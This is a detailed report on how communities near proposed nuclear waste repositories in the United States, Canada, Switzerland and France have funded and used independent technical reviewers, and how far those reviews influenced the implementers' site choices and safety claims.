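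Water may carry radioactive material away from a repository quickly through cracks in the rock or slowly through its tiny pores. To find out which route water took, the county's scientists examined rock chips from the borehole under microscopes. They concluded that in the harder volcanic layers water had mostly travelled through cracks and still did, which is bad for a repository. But the walls of many cracks had altered to a depth of up to half a millimetre and now contained minerals, such as zeolites and clays, that can capture some radioactive substances. The scientists had not yet established whether water stayed in contact with these minerals long enough to make much difference.

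The county said the Department changed several practices after discussions with it. The Department paid more attention to limiting the water its builders used in the tunnel, since that water could confuse measurements of the natural moisture. It did more detailed studies in the tunnel and improved its interpretation of isotopes, which scientists were using to trace how quickly rainwater had moved down through the mountain. The two sides also worked out a better procedure for testing how easily air passed through the rock. The county called the Department "very responsive", a description the state's nuclear waste agency would have been unlikely to use. The changes were useful but fairly small, and the county was describing its own success in a report on a grant from the Department.

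### The wells south of the mountain

Groundwater from beneath Yucca Mountain flows broadly south, towards the farming community of Amargosa Valley about 20 miles (32 kilometres) away. It passes through volcanic rock and then alluvium, the sand and gravel that has washed into the valley. Radioactive material might travel much more slowly than the water in the alluvium, because some of the material sticks to the grains.

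The Department relied on this delay as a principal part of its safety argument. The NRC calculated that doses would be five times higher without any delay below the water table, though still under the expected legal limit. Yet detailed study of the alluvium began only around 1999, more than a decade after Congress chose the site.

Nye County filled much of the gap through its Early Warning Drilling Program, which the Department funded. From January 1999 to March 2002, the county drilled about 23,225 feet (7 kilometres) in all and completed 26 wells, the deepest 3,075 feet, according to Downing, Hammermiester and Gilmore (2002), who worked for the county's natural resources department. The programme's first purpose was to set up a system to warn residents if contamination ever moved towards them, and its second was to find out how the groundwater moved. The county recorded the rock layers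 and tested the water's chemistry, its level and how easily it flowed through the ground.

The third phase alone consisted of 13 boreholes, according to Nye County (2003). Nye County's *Tracer Test Results* (2008) describes seven tracer tests that the county carried out at one group of wells in 2004 and 2005. In such a test, scientists put a harmless substance into the groundwater and measure how much comes back, and how fast, at the same well or a neighbouring one. The results directly indicate how the alluvium would carry or delay a contaminant.

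The Department and the regulator both used the programme. In *Summary of Early Warning Drilling Program Data Relevant to Radionuclide Transport* (2001), the NRC's research contractor, CNWRA, called it the Department's "primary data source" for the alluvium. CNWRA also analysed rock chips from two of the boreholes and expected the results to help the NRC review the project. The Department agreed with NRC staff that it would use the county's wells to show that its calculations covered the natural variation in the alluvium. It also ran its own tracer tests in one of the wells.

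The Department had to check outside data against its quality rules before using them in a licence application. *Data Qualification Report* describes one such check, in which the Department compared the county's water-level measurements with those of the US Geological Survey. According to Nye County, Nick Stellavato, its first representative at the site, had insisted that the data be good enough for everyone to use. In an appendix to *Saturated Zone Site-Scale Flow Model* (2007), the Department used the chemistry of water from the wells as a separate check on its groundwater model.

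This success made the county's role harder to define, because it had set out to check the Department's work and became one of the Department's main suppliers of data. NRC staff were uneasy about the Department's reliance on a programme it did not fully control. The county had placed some wells to answer its own questions, including the origin of old spring deposits, and those wells were not on the route the Department expected contamination to take. The drillers also often brought up loose chips instead of the intact samples laboratories would have preferred, which makes it harder to measure how strongly the alluvium holds radioactive material. If the safety case depends on the county's measurements, somebody other than the county also has to check them, and the NRC's contractor did some of that work.

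Inyo County, across the border in California, contains most of Death Valley, where groundwater from the region emerges in springs. Its consultants studied deeper water, in a layer of carbonate rock beneath the volcanic rock. This water was under enough pressure to push upwards, which would tend to keep contamination out. The consultants warned that heavy pumping elsewhere could lower the pressure and remove this protection. Nye County's wells were more directly useful to the Department's calculations, but Inyo's consultants had identified a risk from human activity that might arise long after the repository closed.

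### From research contracts to licensing objections

In June 2008, the Department applied for permission to build the repository. Anyone who wanted to challenge the application at a hearing had to submit formal objections, called contentions. Each one had to identify a specific fault in the application and support it with facts or expert opinion, so a general complaint that the mountain was unsafe would not qualify.

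Nevada submitted 229 contentions, on subjects such as volcanic eruptions, water seeping into the tunnels and corrosion of the metal around the waste. The state had been paying experts on volcanoes, groundwater and repository engineering since at least the mid-1990s, so it had people who could go through thousands of pages and dispute particular assumptions. Because the contentions were about the 2008 application, few can have come directly from a 1995 study. The earlier grants had mainly given the state specialists who already knew the site.

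In May 2009 the NRC's licensing boards admitted nearly 300 contentions, more than 200 of them from Nevada. That was over nine-tenths of what the state had submitted. The boards also admitted Nye and Inyo counties as parties.

Admission means only that an objection is specific and well enough supported to deserve a hearing. The admission rate is still impressive for a state that the Department had often treated as a nuisance, and lawyers could not have achieved it without technical experts. No one knows how many of the objections were right, because the NRC suspended the hearing in 2011, before anyone had argued the technical evidence. The Obama administration had tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress had stopped funding the project. NRC staff finished their own safety review in January 2015 and found that the Department met most of the requirements. They did not recommend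 permission to build, partly because the Department lacked the necessary land and water rights.

### An opponent and a willing host

The state and Nye County drew money under the same section of the law but used it very differently. Nye County's drilling programme and the state's hydrologist, Linda Lehman, both appear on agendas from 1999 and 2001 of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, the federal panel of scientists that reviewed the Department's work. Both were presenting groundwater research that the waste fund had probably paid for. In 2012 Nye County's commissioners wrote to the Energy Secretary that they would accept the repository, while the state continued to oppose it.

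Nevada took tens of millions of dollars in review money and became no friendlier to the repository, which is fairly good evidence that such money doesn't buy consent. The experience also suggests that funded reviewers don't always find a reason to object, since a county with its own laboratory results remained willing to host the site.

However, the restrictions did not affect the two equally. "Scientific oversight" describes a drilling programme well, but it poorly describes a state's effort to persuade the rest of the country that a repository is a mistake. Congress never told Nevada what its scientists should conclude, but each new rule made it harder for the state to use the grant to act on their conclusions. A fee-payer could reply that the state was free to campaign with its own taxes, and it did. In 2001 the legislature created an account to fund efforts to prevent the repository,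 according to the Nevada Revised Statutes (2017).

Lincoln County and the city of Caliente disagreed with the state and passed a joint resolution in favour of a temporary waste store in the county. In August 1995 the state sued to remove the officials responsible from office. It hired four expert witnesses, three of whom already had contracts with its nuclear waste agency. GAO confirmed that the state had paid them for the case from its own budget. But the grants had still helped to keep those experts available, and an accounting rule could not easily prevent that.

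### The position in 2026

Congress has not funded the licensing of Yucca Mountain since fiscal 2010, and the review grants stopped with the project. Nevada continued at its own expense. When the first Trump administration proposed reviving the application, state legislators approved $3.8 million over two years for the nuclear waste agency and about $3.4 million for the attorney general's litigation, according to RadWaste Monitor. Nye County kept measuring water levels, and its *Downloadable Data* includes readings up to June 2021. The Department separately pays the county to sample groundwater near the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site next to Yucca Mountain, according to the site's website.

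Section 116 was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026. If Congress revived the Yucca Mountain project, the state and counties could ask for grants again, though Congress would still have to vote on the money each year.

The Department has meanwhile looked for communities willing to take waste. In 2023 it awarded $26 million to 13 groups, including universities and non-profit organisations, to help communities learn about hosting a temporary store. Some of that money could reach local people through smaller grants, but there was no site or safety case for an expert to examine. In January 2026 the Department asked states whether they were interested in hosting "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal. The request itself did not offer states money to hire reviewers.

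The 1987 amendments still reserve section 116 grants for Nevada. If another state volunteered to host a permanent repository, Congress would have to change the act to make it eligible, or the Department would have to negotiate separate funding. The act does offer the same kind of grant to hosts of a federal temporary storage site, under another section of the U.S. Code. As written, it therefore gives a county asked to store spent fuel for a few decades a clearer right to funding for its own experts than a state outside Nevada asked to store it permanently.

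## Canada: expert reviews paid for by the implementer

In Canada, the implementer, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), paid for prospective host communities to have its work checked. The country's nuclear power producers set up the NWMO in 2002, and it was looking for a place to bury used reactor fuel. Its last two candidate sites were both in Ontario. One was in South Bruce, a farming municipality in the south of the province. The other was in the north-west, near the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, and the NWMO chose it in November 2024. South Bruce published its contract with the NWMO and its reviewers' reports, so outsiders can see fairly well how the arrangement worked. All sums below are in Canadian dollars.

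### What the NWMO agreed to pay for

South Bruce's council adopted 36 principles for judging the project. One was that the NWMO should fund experts for whatever reviews and independent assessments the municipality thought necessary. The NWMO and Municipality of South Bruce's *Amended & Restated Multi-Year Funding Agreement* (2023), first signed in 2020, gave the municipality less freedom, because the NWMO had to agree to the budget and work plan it proposed each autumn. The municipality could move amounts under $25,000 between activities without asking. Disputes over money would go first to the two sides' managers, and then to the council and the NWMO's vice-president of site selection. The agreement did not provide for an outside arbiter.

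The municipality chose and hired the consultants. Its project manager, Dave Rushton, says in the NWMO's *Local activities* that the municipality ran an independent process to find them. GHD, an engineering consultancy, did most of the safety reviews, working with the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada (RSIC) on radiation. The budget line for outside reviews did not list the questions in advance. The municipality was to work out the subjects from what residents had said they cared about, so the NWMO approved the money without approving each question.

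The first budget, for the year starting in July 2020, included $190,000 for technical studies and assessments. The figure was $856,430 in 2022, $863,000 in 2023 and $397,000 in 2024. These sums also covered the municipality's own studies, so the safety reviews cost less than these totals. In most years the municipality spent more on staff and administration than on consultants for this work, which is reasonable because the reviews have to be commissioned and read.

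The same agreement also covered community benefits. The 2022 budget included $4 million for "near-term investments", among them $475,000 for a fire engine and $1.5 million for wastewater works. South Bruce also received $300,000 a year for a community well-being fund. One contract with one payer thus covered both review work and local benefits in South Bruce, whereas Östhammar in Sweden keeps its work on the two separate.

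In return, the municipality sent the NWMO quarterly accounts and a copy or agreed summary of each finished assessment. The agreement stated that signing it did not mean consenting to the repository, but it also recorded the municipality's willingness to stay in the selection process. The funding would end if the municipality withdrew, so a council that decided to leave after reading its experts' reports would have lost the money for further advice. The NWMO had agreed, however, to act reasonably about costs the council had already committed to.

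### From the municipality's question to the reviewers' answer

In February 2021, for example, the municipality of South Bruce issued a statement of work for a study of how the project could affect residents' radiological safety in every phase, from preparing the site to the period after closure. It requested plain language suitable for readers with a high-school education. The NWMO hired the consultancy Arcadis to write the study, and South Bruce had its own reviewers check it.

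The municipality and the NWMO had jointly written a protocol for such reviews. The reviewers commented on the statement of work, read the draft, discussed their first comments with the municipality and sent them to the NWMO. Everyone then met to discuss the comments. The reviewers agreed to drop those on matters such as structure and spelling, and some others turned out not to apply. This saved time, but the published table lists only the comments that remained after the meeting with the NWMO.

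Arcadis produced its draft in April 2023. GHD and RSIC's *Peer Review Report* (2023) lists 23 comments on it, Arcadis's reply to each and the reviewers' verdict on the revised draft, plus one new comment. Checking the revised draft was useful because it showed whether Arcadis had made the changes it agreed to. For example, the reviewers had pointed out that the draft could give the impression that a safety assessment of the repository's operation already existed. Arcadis agreed to reword the sentence, but the reviewers found that the revised draft still did not fix the problem.

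Most of the changes made the study clearer or more accurate:

- The draft described radiation doses from radon only as much lower than other doses, so the reviewers asked for figures. Arcadis added several, including 0.00011 millisieverts a year for someone living 100 metres from the release point during construction, against the public limit of 1 millisievert.
- The draft said that HEPA filters, which trap fine particles, would control emissions to the air. The reviewers replied that these filters would not stop iodine-129 and that the plant might need carbon filters. Arcadis deleted the word "HEPA".
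- The reviewers objected to a picture of fuel storage at a different nuclear site as somewhat misleading, and Arcadis removed it.
- They called a reference to nuclear power as "carbon-free" an opinion with no place in a safety study, and Arcadis took that out too.

The revised study no longer overstates what one kind of filter can do, but residents who read it would not learn that iodine might need a different kind. None of these changes altered the repository, which was still a conceptual design.

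The reviewers also noted that the study left out the transport of used fuel. The NWMO's side answered that transport was outside the study's scope, and it made no changes. The council had a separate principle on safe transport, but the reviewers could not make this study cover the subject.

### The sentence about decommissioning

The reviewers and Arcadis disagreed most clearly about decommissioning, when workers would take down the buildings on the surface. The draft's chapter on operation said any radiological effects during closure and decommissioning should be smaller than during operation, but it did not otherwise discuss decommissioning. The reviewers suggested deleting the sentence or adding a proper section on the subject.

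Arcadis did neither. Its revised draft kept the claim, added that the effects of operation therefore set an upper bound, and repeated the claim in other chapters. The reviewers marked their comment as not satisfactorily addressed and again recommended removing the sentence. They said that nobody had cited any estimate of the doses during decommissioning, and that workers or the public could receive higher doses than during operation if there had been spills or if the dismantling went badly.

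The claim may well be right, since the used fuel would be underground by then. But the municipality had asked about every phase, and the study gave no figures to support its expectation for this one.

The protocol required reviewers to make sure that the NWMO had adequately addressed their comments, but gave them no way to make it do so. The dispute remains unresolved in the published review, and it is hard to find because it appears only in a table in the body and in an appendix, not in the executive summary or the conclusions. In both of those sections, the reviewers wrote that the radiological risk is quite low during operation and after closure. They were careful not to say the same of decommissioning, but few councillors would notice the omission.

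### What the reviewers had not seen

A more serious problem in the geology review was that the reviewers had not received some of the evidence. The NWMO's *Confidence in Safety* (2023) explained why the organisation believed it could build a safe repository at South Bruce. Boksman, Jasper and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in a memorandum to the municipality, also titled *Confidence in Safety*. They called the report high-quality and said they generally agreed with its findings, but several of their 38 comments concerned the evidence they had not received.

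The NWMO reported that fluids at different depths differed in their main dissolved salts and isotopes, which would suggest that water hardly moves between the layers. The reviewers answered that the report presented data only for chloride, which did not support the claim that the salts and isotopes differed. They had not received the results for groundwater or for water in the rock's pores. They also had not seen the report on the three-dimensional seismic survey, which the NWMO was still preparing.

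They also found an apparent contradiction. The NWMO wrote in its safety report that there were no faults within about 5 kilometres of the site, but in an earlier report on one of the site's boreholes, it had identified two possible fault structures. These may be harmless, and both were in a layer well above the rock meant to hold the waste, but someone who read only the safety report would not have known about them.

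The copper question from Sweden also came up in Canada. The NWMO expected the deep rock to contain too little sulphide to damage its copper-coated containers. The reviewers asked how much sulphide would be too much, and whether anyone had tested this. They also asked whether the NWMO would address several data gaps they had pointed out in earlier reviews.

The NWMO answered the reviewers' questions at a meeting in January 2024, and the reviewers then revised their comments. Unlike the radiation review, the final memorandum has no column for the NWMO's replies, so the public cannot match each question to an answer. The memorandum is dated September 2024. The NWMO's report is dated December 2023, but the reviewers were still treating it as a draft. This makes it unclear how much their comments could change.

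Residents had already heard a simpler message in March 2024, when Windsor News Today's *Peer review supports proposed South Bruce nuclear fuel storage DGR* (2024) reported the municipality's announcement that the reviewers had found no evidence that would stop it from taking the next steps. GHD wrote a plain-language summary, which the municipality said it would mail to every household, according to the Municipality of South Bruce's *Community Liaison Committee learns about safety and natural environment studies*.

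A finding of "no evidence" against a site is weaker when the reviewers are still waiting for the groundwater chemistry. In the reviewers' defence, nobody was licensing a repository yet, and the NWMO planned much more investigation if it chose South Bruce. Besides reading the NWMO's conclusions, they had examined work plans and observed field work, according to GHD's *2024 Technical Peer Review Summary Report* (2024). The report concludes that the results so far helped to support the NWMO's confidence in the site, but it describes the documents the team reviewed as those "made available to GHD". South Bruce's funding agreement provided money for reviewers but, unlike the law in New Mexico, gave no right to the implementer's data.

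### Ignace and Wabigoon Lake

Ignace's published reviews come from a later stage, after the NWMO had chosen its site and applied to the federal authorities. In February 2026, the township's consultant, Hardy Stevenson and Associates, reviewed the NWMO's first description of the project. The authorities collected the issues participants had raised, and the NWMO responded to them. The consultant's *Township of Ignace Peer Review on the NWMO Response* (2026) reviewed that response in April.

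The Township of Ignace submitted the second review to the federal assessment, where anyone can read it. South Bruce's reviewers reported to the municipality and the NWMO, and the municipality put their reports on its website. Ignace's reviews went directly to the bodies that will assess the project, which gives the NWMO a stronger reason to answer them. They also competed for attention with many other comments, since the first round drew more than 900. Ignace had already agreed to be a host, so its experts could influence the conditions and the design but not that decision.

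Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation has a stronger position. According to Link2Build's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) announces the five companies selected*, the Nation will develop and run its own regulatory assessment and approval process, and construction cannot begin until the project passes both that process and the federal one. Technical reviewers working for the Nation would therefore advise a body that can refuse approval. The Nation will presumably also decide how much of their work to publish, since it runs the process.

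### Federal money for participants

Two federal bodies also have participant funding programmes, which pay people to take part in reviewing nuclear projects. The Impact Assessment Agency examines the effects of large projects, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is the nuclear regulator. They are assessing the repository together. The implementer does not approve the applicant's budget under either programme.

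The regulator's programme is open to Indigenous peoples, members of the public and other interested parties, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Grants and Contributions*. For a recent waste facility project at another site, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2026) said it wanted the money to produce "new, distinctive and valuable information" for its decision. A funding review committee considered the application and recommended what to award. The programme has also paid a long-standing opponent of the industry, the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, to review a licence application for a waste facility in Quebec and submit its views.

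In one early award for the NWMO's repository, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada gave the Northwestern Ontario Métis Community $5,000 in September 2025 to help it prepare for consultation and take part, according to the agency's *Grants and Contributions* (2025). That might pay for a few days of a specialist's time. The agency announced further funding on 5 January 2026 in *Comments invited on the summary of the Initial Project Description* (2026).

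The first comment period opened the same day and closed on 4 February. A group that needed the money to hire an expert would have had 30 days to apply, receive an award, find one and write its comments. The funding was probably more useful for later rounds. A second comment period ran from 10 April to 10 May, and the full impact assessment began on 3 July, after the agency had stopped taking applications.

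An earlier Ontario project, a repository for less radioactive waste, gives a better idea of the size of a full round of awards. In January 2017 the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, the federal agency at the time, divided $146,121 among ten applicants for the remaining steps of the assessment, according to its *Deep Geologic Repository Project* (2017). The average was less than $15,000 each, on top of earlier awards. South Bruce's 2023 budget for studies and reviews was almost six times the total. The comparison is rough, because South Bruce was also studying subjects such as housing and jobs, but $15,000 would not pay for a team like GHD's, which had more than 70 specialists.

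The two kinds of funding can be combined. Another of South Bruce's principles asked the NWMO to cover the municipality's costs in the federal reviews where participant funding fell short. This would have given the municipality enough money to take part properly, but the implementer would again have been the main payer.

### Does the NWMO's money compromise the advice?

Protect Our Waterways, a group of South Bruce residents opposed to the repository, argued that the NWMO and the municipality were not independent of each other. The NWMO needed a site and the municipality wanted economic growth, so both had reasons to want the project. In a brief to Parliament, the group also said that the NWMO was paying for municipal staff "to support their cause". By this argument, the reviewers worked for a client that received NWMO money and had its own reasons to prefer favourable findings.

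The Municipality of South Bruce replied in its *Addressing Principles Summary* that it needed outside expertise and local taxpayers could not afford it. That is a good reason for somebody else to pay, but it doesn't explain why the NWMO should. In Sweden the industry also pays, but a government office approves the claims.

The contract provides some protection. The municipality hired the reviewers, the agreement did not specify what they should conclude, and Ontario's freedom of information law applied to the municipality's records. Professional duties also help, since Ontario's code of ethics requires engineers to treat public welfare as paramount, and GHD's project manager signed the radiation review as a licensed engineer. But the code does not cover everyone on such a team, and it is more likely to deter false statements than to make a summary blunt.

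Publication is probably the best safeguard of the three. Anyone can read that the reviewers rejected the claim about decommissioning and had not seen the groundwater results. The reports suggest that the reviewers felt able to criticise the NWMO. But the safeguard depends on somebody reading the tables, because the reviewers' summaries were consistently milder than their detailed comments. The municipality's account of the process may have encouraged the milder summaries. The Municipality of South Bruce's *Studies and Reports* says it retained independent experts "to confirm that the methodology and findings are valid", which makes a favourable answer sound like the purpose of the reviews.

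The terms of the funding are a clearer weakness than the reviewers' mild conclusions, which don't prove bias because the rock at South Bruce may simply be good. The NWMO agreed the budget every year, decided when to release its data, and would stop paying if the municipality withdrew, so even an honest reviewer would have worked within those limits.

The arrangement had one large advantage over the federal programmes, which was that South Bruce had experts for four years before the NWMO chose a site, while the municipality could still say no. But the agreement's budgets included no money for residents who distrusted the council to hire their own reviewers. The federal programmes can pay groups of such residents, but the assessment of this repository began only after the NWMO had chosen the site.

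## Switzerland and France: experts hired by cantons and by a local commission

Switzerland's cantons, the country's states, have their own group of scientists to review the search for a repository. In France, a local commission near the planned site has hired outside reviewers one study at a time. Neither the cantons nor the commission can veto a repository, so their experts have to persuade the people who decide. In 2016, the Swiss experts objected to the implementer's proposal to drop one area from the search, and in 2022 the implementer chose that area for the repository.

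### The cantons' place in the Swiss search

The operators of Switzerland's nuclear power stations and the federal government founded Nagra, the Swiss implementer, in 1972. The Federal Office of Energy (BFE) runs the search for a site in three stages, and the nuclear safety inspectorate, ENSI, is the regulator. The Federal Council, the national government, decides at the end of each stage. After the third, it can grant a general licence. Parliament must approve the licence, and voters can demand a national referendum on it. Construction and operating licences come later.

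BFE's *Sachplan geologische Tiefenlager Konzeptteil* (2008) sets the rules for the search for a repository site. It ranks safety above land use and local economics, and it gives the cantons an independent group of experts, known as KES, to help them assess the safety documents. A committee of cantonal ministers appoints the group and makes recommendations to the federal government. Cantonal officials in a working group called AG SiKa organise the reviews and publish them jointly with the experts.

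The waste producers pay for much of the siting process, but the cantons have less financial security than the federal office, BFE. BFE can charge fees for its work and planned to bill most of the costs to the producers. The producers' payments to the cantons and their experts were formally voluntary and covered only part of what the cantons spent, according to Ausschuss der Kantone's *Sachplan geologische Tiefenlager Stellungnahme zu Etappe 2* (2017). There had recently been talk of cutting these payments, but the ministers refused to accept less than the existing level.

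The timing was awkward because the experts had just spent two years disputing a proposal from Nagra, an organization the producers had helped to found. The federal plan gave the cantons some protection, since the producers could stop paying but could not remove the expert group from the procedure.

### Why Nagra wanted to drop Nördlich Lägern

The first stage ended in November 2011 with six areas under consideration, according to BFE. In the second, Nagra had to compare them and propose at least two for a high-level waste repository and at least two for a repository for less radioactive waste. It could drop only areas that had clear disadvantages compared with the others.

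On 30 January 2015 Nagra proposed to continue with two areas, Jura Ost and Zürich Nordost, either of which could hold both types of repository. It wanted to set aside the other four, including Nördlich Lägern, which lies north-west of the town of Bülach, partly in the canton of Zurich and partly in Aargau.

The cantonal experts' *Fachbericht vom 11. Januar 2016 zum 2x2-Vorschlag der Nagra* (AG SiKa/KES, 2016) explains Nagra's reasoning. In all three relevant areas, the waste would go into Opalinus Clay, a dense claystone. At Nördlich Lägern the clay slopes down towards the south, which puts much of it very deep. Nagra had set a new maximum depth of 700 metres for high-level waste, which ruled out a large part of the area.

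The limit came from a calculation about damaged rock. Digging a tunnel loosens the rock around it, and Nagra wanted at least 35 metres of undisturbed clay between the loosened rock and the edge of the clay layer. If the layer is 80 metres thick and the tunnel runs through the middle, there are 40 metres of clay above it and 40 below, so the loosened rock can extend no more than 5 metres. In Nagra's calculations, a tunnel at 700 metres met this condition and one at 900 metres fell far short of it.

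Nagra also claimed that a repository at Nördlich Lägern would take up more ground. It estimated 8 to 12 square kilometres for high-level waste, compared with 6 at Zürich Nordost and 6 to 9 at Jura Ost. It assumed that Nördlich Lägern had more small faults, which the tunnels would have to avoid. Nagra concluded that the site had too little room, because it had less usable clay and would need a larger repository.

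### The experts' objections

Nagra's main documents drew on about 180 further reports. The cantonal experts had limited means, so they examined four subjects: earthquakes and faults, tunnelling, erosion and the dose calculations. They agreed with most of the proposal and objected only to dropping the Nördlich Lägern area. They supported dropping the three other areas and said those should never be reconsidered.

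The group brought in Kalman Kovári, a tunnelling engineer, to examine the depth limit. He gave four reasons for rejecting the 5-metre rule and thought any one of them would be enough:

- Opalinus Clay seals its own cracks, so the loosened rock would hardly differ from the rest after a thousand years.
- Nagra's own dose calculations barely changed when it assumed that the loosened rock let water through 100,000 times more easily than intact clay.
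- The calculated doses also barely changed when the waste had only about 25 metres of clay above it instead of 35.
- Under the Opalinus Clay there are more than 20 metres of another clay-rich rock that is almost as tight. Builders could place the tunnels up to 10 metres lower and allow 15 metres of loosened rock.

He added that the rule would require builders to get the depth right to within a few metres, which is oddly precise when so much else about a repository is uncertain. He concluded that a repository at 900 metres was possible in principle.

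Two of these arguments depend on Nagra's dose calculations, which Kovári assumed were correct. Bruno Baltes, who reviewed those calculations for the same group, warned that they were too simplified to show that an area was safe, or that two areas were equally safe. The two experts could both be right, since a model can be too crude to show that a site is safe and still show that one detail makes little difference. But Kovári's case would have been weaker if better models had later shown that the loosened rock mattered more.

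Alan Green, a geophysicist, examined the evidence for faults. Geologists map faults by sending vibrations into the ground and recording the echoes. Nagra had surveyed Zürich Nordost in three dimensions but had only two-dimensional slices for Nördlich Lägern, and it had filled the gaps with a statistical estimate. Green thought Nagra had used an unsuitable method and misread some of the data. He found about 20 square kilometres in the north-east of the area with no credible evidence of a fault that would force a change of layout. He accepted that Nördlich Lägern might need more room than Zürich Nordost, but he would have assumed 6 square kilometres for all three areas until Nagra had surveyed it properly.

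Nagra also wanted to avoid part of the north-east because of a suspected deep fault zone. The visible evidence was a slight bend in the rock layers, which steepened from 3–5 degrees to 5–7 degrees over several hundred metres. Green found that this was not enough to rule out the area.

In the erosion review, depth was an advantage. The waste has to stay isolated for a million years, during which glaciers and rivers may cut deep new channels into northern Switzerland. Erich Müller and Stefan Schmid thought a channel reaching 300 metres below the present local erosion level was plausible at Zürich Nordost. In their pessimistic scenario, Jura Ost would have practically no usable ground left. Nördlich Lägern was the only one of the three sites where erosion did not concern them, because the clay there is so deep.

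The experts also criticised Nagra's scoring. Six of the 20 indicators that Nagra considered decisive concerned depth, so Nagra could count the same property against an area several times. In June 2015 the experts had asked Nagra for a table showing step by step how it had scored each area, but Nagra did not bring one to the meeting.

Based on the evidence available in 2016, they thought all three areas met the minimum requirements and had different weaknesses. They wanted Nagra to investigate all three, but did not claim that Nördlich Lägern was the best. They also worried about the term "set aside". When they asked in February 2015 whether it meant permanent exclusion, Nagra indirectly confirmed that it did.

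### What the experts added to ENSI's review

ENSI had objected four months before the cantonal report. On 9 September 2015, it announced that it would demand more evidence on the depth limit. In November it told Nagra that its rock mechanics data, assumptions and design criteria were "not sufficient and not robust". The objection concerned one of 40 indicators, though ENSI expected that a change to the depth could affect others.

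Nagra supplied the extra documents in July 2016. Basler & Hofmann (2017), an engineering firm that reviewed them for ENSI, found them extensive and generally very detailed. According to KNS, the federal nuclear safety commission, ENSI still decided that Nördlich Lägern had no clear disadvantages and rejected the proposal to drop it. ENSI had help with this work from a standing group of geological experts, the national mapping agency and numerous other specialists (ENSI, 2017).

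The cantonal experts identified depth as a key question early on and commissioned their own study, but the regulator had already acted by the time they published it. Nördlich Lägern would therefore probably have stayed in the search even if the cantons had not hired experts.

The cantons' experts went further than ENSI had in November 2015. ENSI demanded more calculations on depth, while the cantonal report also disputed the faults and the space requirement and argued that erosion favoured Nördlich Lägern. Kovári thought the existing evidence was enough to keep the area, and that Nagra should spend its time designing actual repositories at 700 and 900 metres. The ministers adopted that recommendation in 2017.

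The cantonal experts' most important contribution may have come in 2013, two years before the dispute, when they worked with ENSI to clarify when Nagra could drop an area. They settled on a strict test, under which a disadvantage had to hold up even after allowing for uncertainties in the data. Nagra's case against Nördlich Lägern depended on uncertain data about faults and contested assumptions about tunnels, so it was always likely to fail that test. Helping to write the test is very useful to a reviewer, though the reports don't make clear how much of the wording came from the cantons' side.

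The experts also gave the cantons a way to criticise the regulator. The ministers wrote in 2017 that ENSI's review of rock mechanics and tunnelling needed to improve. ENSI met the experts about the dose calculations after publishing its opinion, and then gave less weight to the claim that all the areas were equally suitable. It said it would consider their criticism in its rules for the third stage. This concession was useful, but it does not appear in ENSI's published opinion.

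Zurich and Aargau officials signed a report that kept an area in their own cantons under consideration, even though a canton might be expected to hire experts to keep the repository away. Their motives may have been mixed, since each canton also contained one of the two areas Nagra preferred, and a third candidate made both of those less likely to be chosen. But the report accepted nearly everything else Nagra had proposed, so it would be hard to describe it as an attempt to stop the project.

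### Nagra changes its mind

The Federal Council kept all three areas in 2018, and Nagra began deep drilling in 2019. About a year and a half later, Nagra announced in *«In allen drei Gebieten könnten wir ein sicheres Tiefenlager bauen»* that each area had enough space for a repository holding all the country's waste. In 2015 Nagra had wanted to drop Nördlich Lägern for lack of space.

On 12 September 2022 Nagra proposed Nördlich Lägern as the site. Philipp Senn, a Nagra manager, told the nuclear industry journal atw (2024) that all three areas met the requirements, and that Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern for its quality, stability and flexibility. By quality he meant the distance between the Opalinus Clay and the nearest water-bearing rock, which was greatest there. His points about stability and flexibility fit the cantonal experts' arguments about erosion and space fairly well. Nagra now plans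 to build the repository much deeper than the 700-metre limit it set in 2015.

Nagra's *Why Nördlich Lägern after all?* attributes the change to new data from the third stage, and acknowledges ENSI's criticism that Nagra had not supported its engineering concerns with enough evidence. That explanation is reasonable, because nobody had the drilling results in 2016 and the cantonal experts had said that only better surveys could settle some of the questions. But Nagra collected those results at Nördlich Lägern only because the area was still in the search. If the federal government had accepted the 2015 proposal, Nagra would probably have applied to build in an area it now considers less suitable, without learning that Nördlich Lägern was better.

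### The Swiss project in 2026

Nagra applied for two general licences on 19 November 2024, according to Nagra's *Erläuterungsbericht zu den Rahmenbewilligungsgesuchen* (2025). One is for the repository at Haberstal, in the municipality of Stadel, and the other is for a plant in Würenlingen that will package the spent fuel. Three local municipalities invited Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, to the region, and BFE's *Informationsveranstaltung zum Verfahren für ein geologisches Tiefenlager mit Bundesrat Albert Rösti* (2026) announced a public meeting with him on 7 September 2026. The Federal Council plans to decide in 2029, according to BFE (2026).

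The cantons had seen a problem with this timetable in 2017. Nagra's choice of a site would in practice be final, because politicians could hardly return to another area afterwards, but the wider public consultation could follow as much as seven years later. The ministers did not want to leave a region uncertain for that long without an official, detailed discussion of the choice.

They still had experts to examine it. BFE's *Aufgaben und Mitglieder der Gremien des Standortauswahlverfahrens* (2024) lists seven members of the cantonal expert group as of August 2024, including Green, Müller and Schmid, who had worked on the 2016 report. These three knew from the earlier dispute what Nagra had said about the site. The group's members also sit on a technical forum with Nagra, ENSI and several local groups opposed to the repository, so its knowledge is available to people outside the cantonal governments.

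### The commission at Bure

The French implementer, Andra, began building an underground laboratory in 2000 at Bure, a village in eastern France. It plans to bury the country's most dangerous waste nearby, in a project called Cigéo. A local information and monitoring commission, usually called the CLIS, after its French initials, brings together local councillors, members of parliament, state officials, environmental groups, trade unions and others. It includes supporters and opponents by design, unlike a Swedish municipal council.

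Under the French waste law of 2006, the state pays half of the commission's costs and companies involved in managing radioactive waste pay the other half. The law also lets the commission order second opinions from approved laboratories. Both payers have a stake in the outcome, because the companies need somewhere to put their waste and Andra is a state agency. But the commission does not need Andra's approval to hire a reviewer, which makes it more independent than a Canadian municipality that agrees its budget with the implementer.

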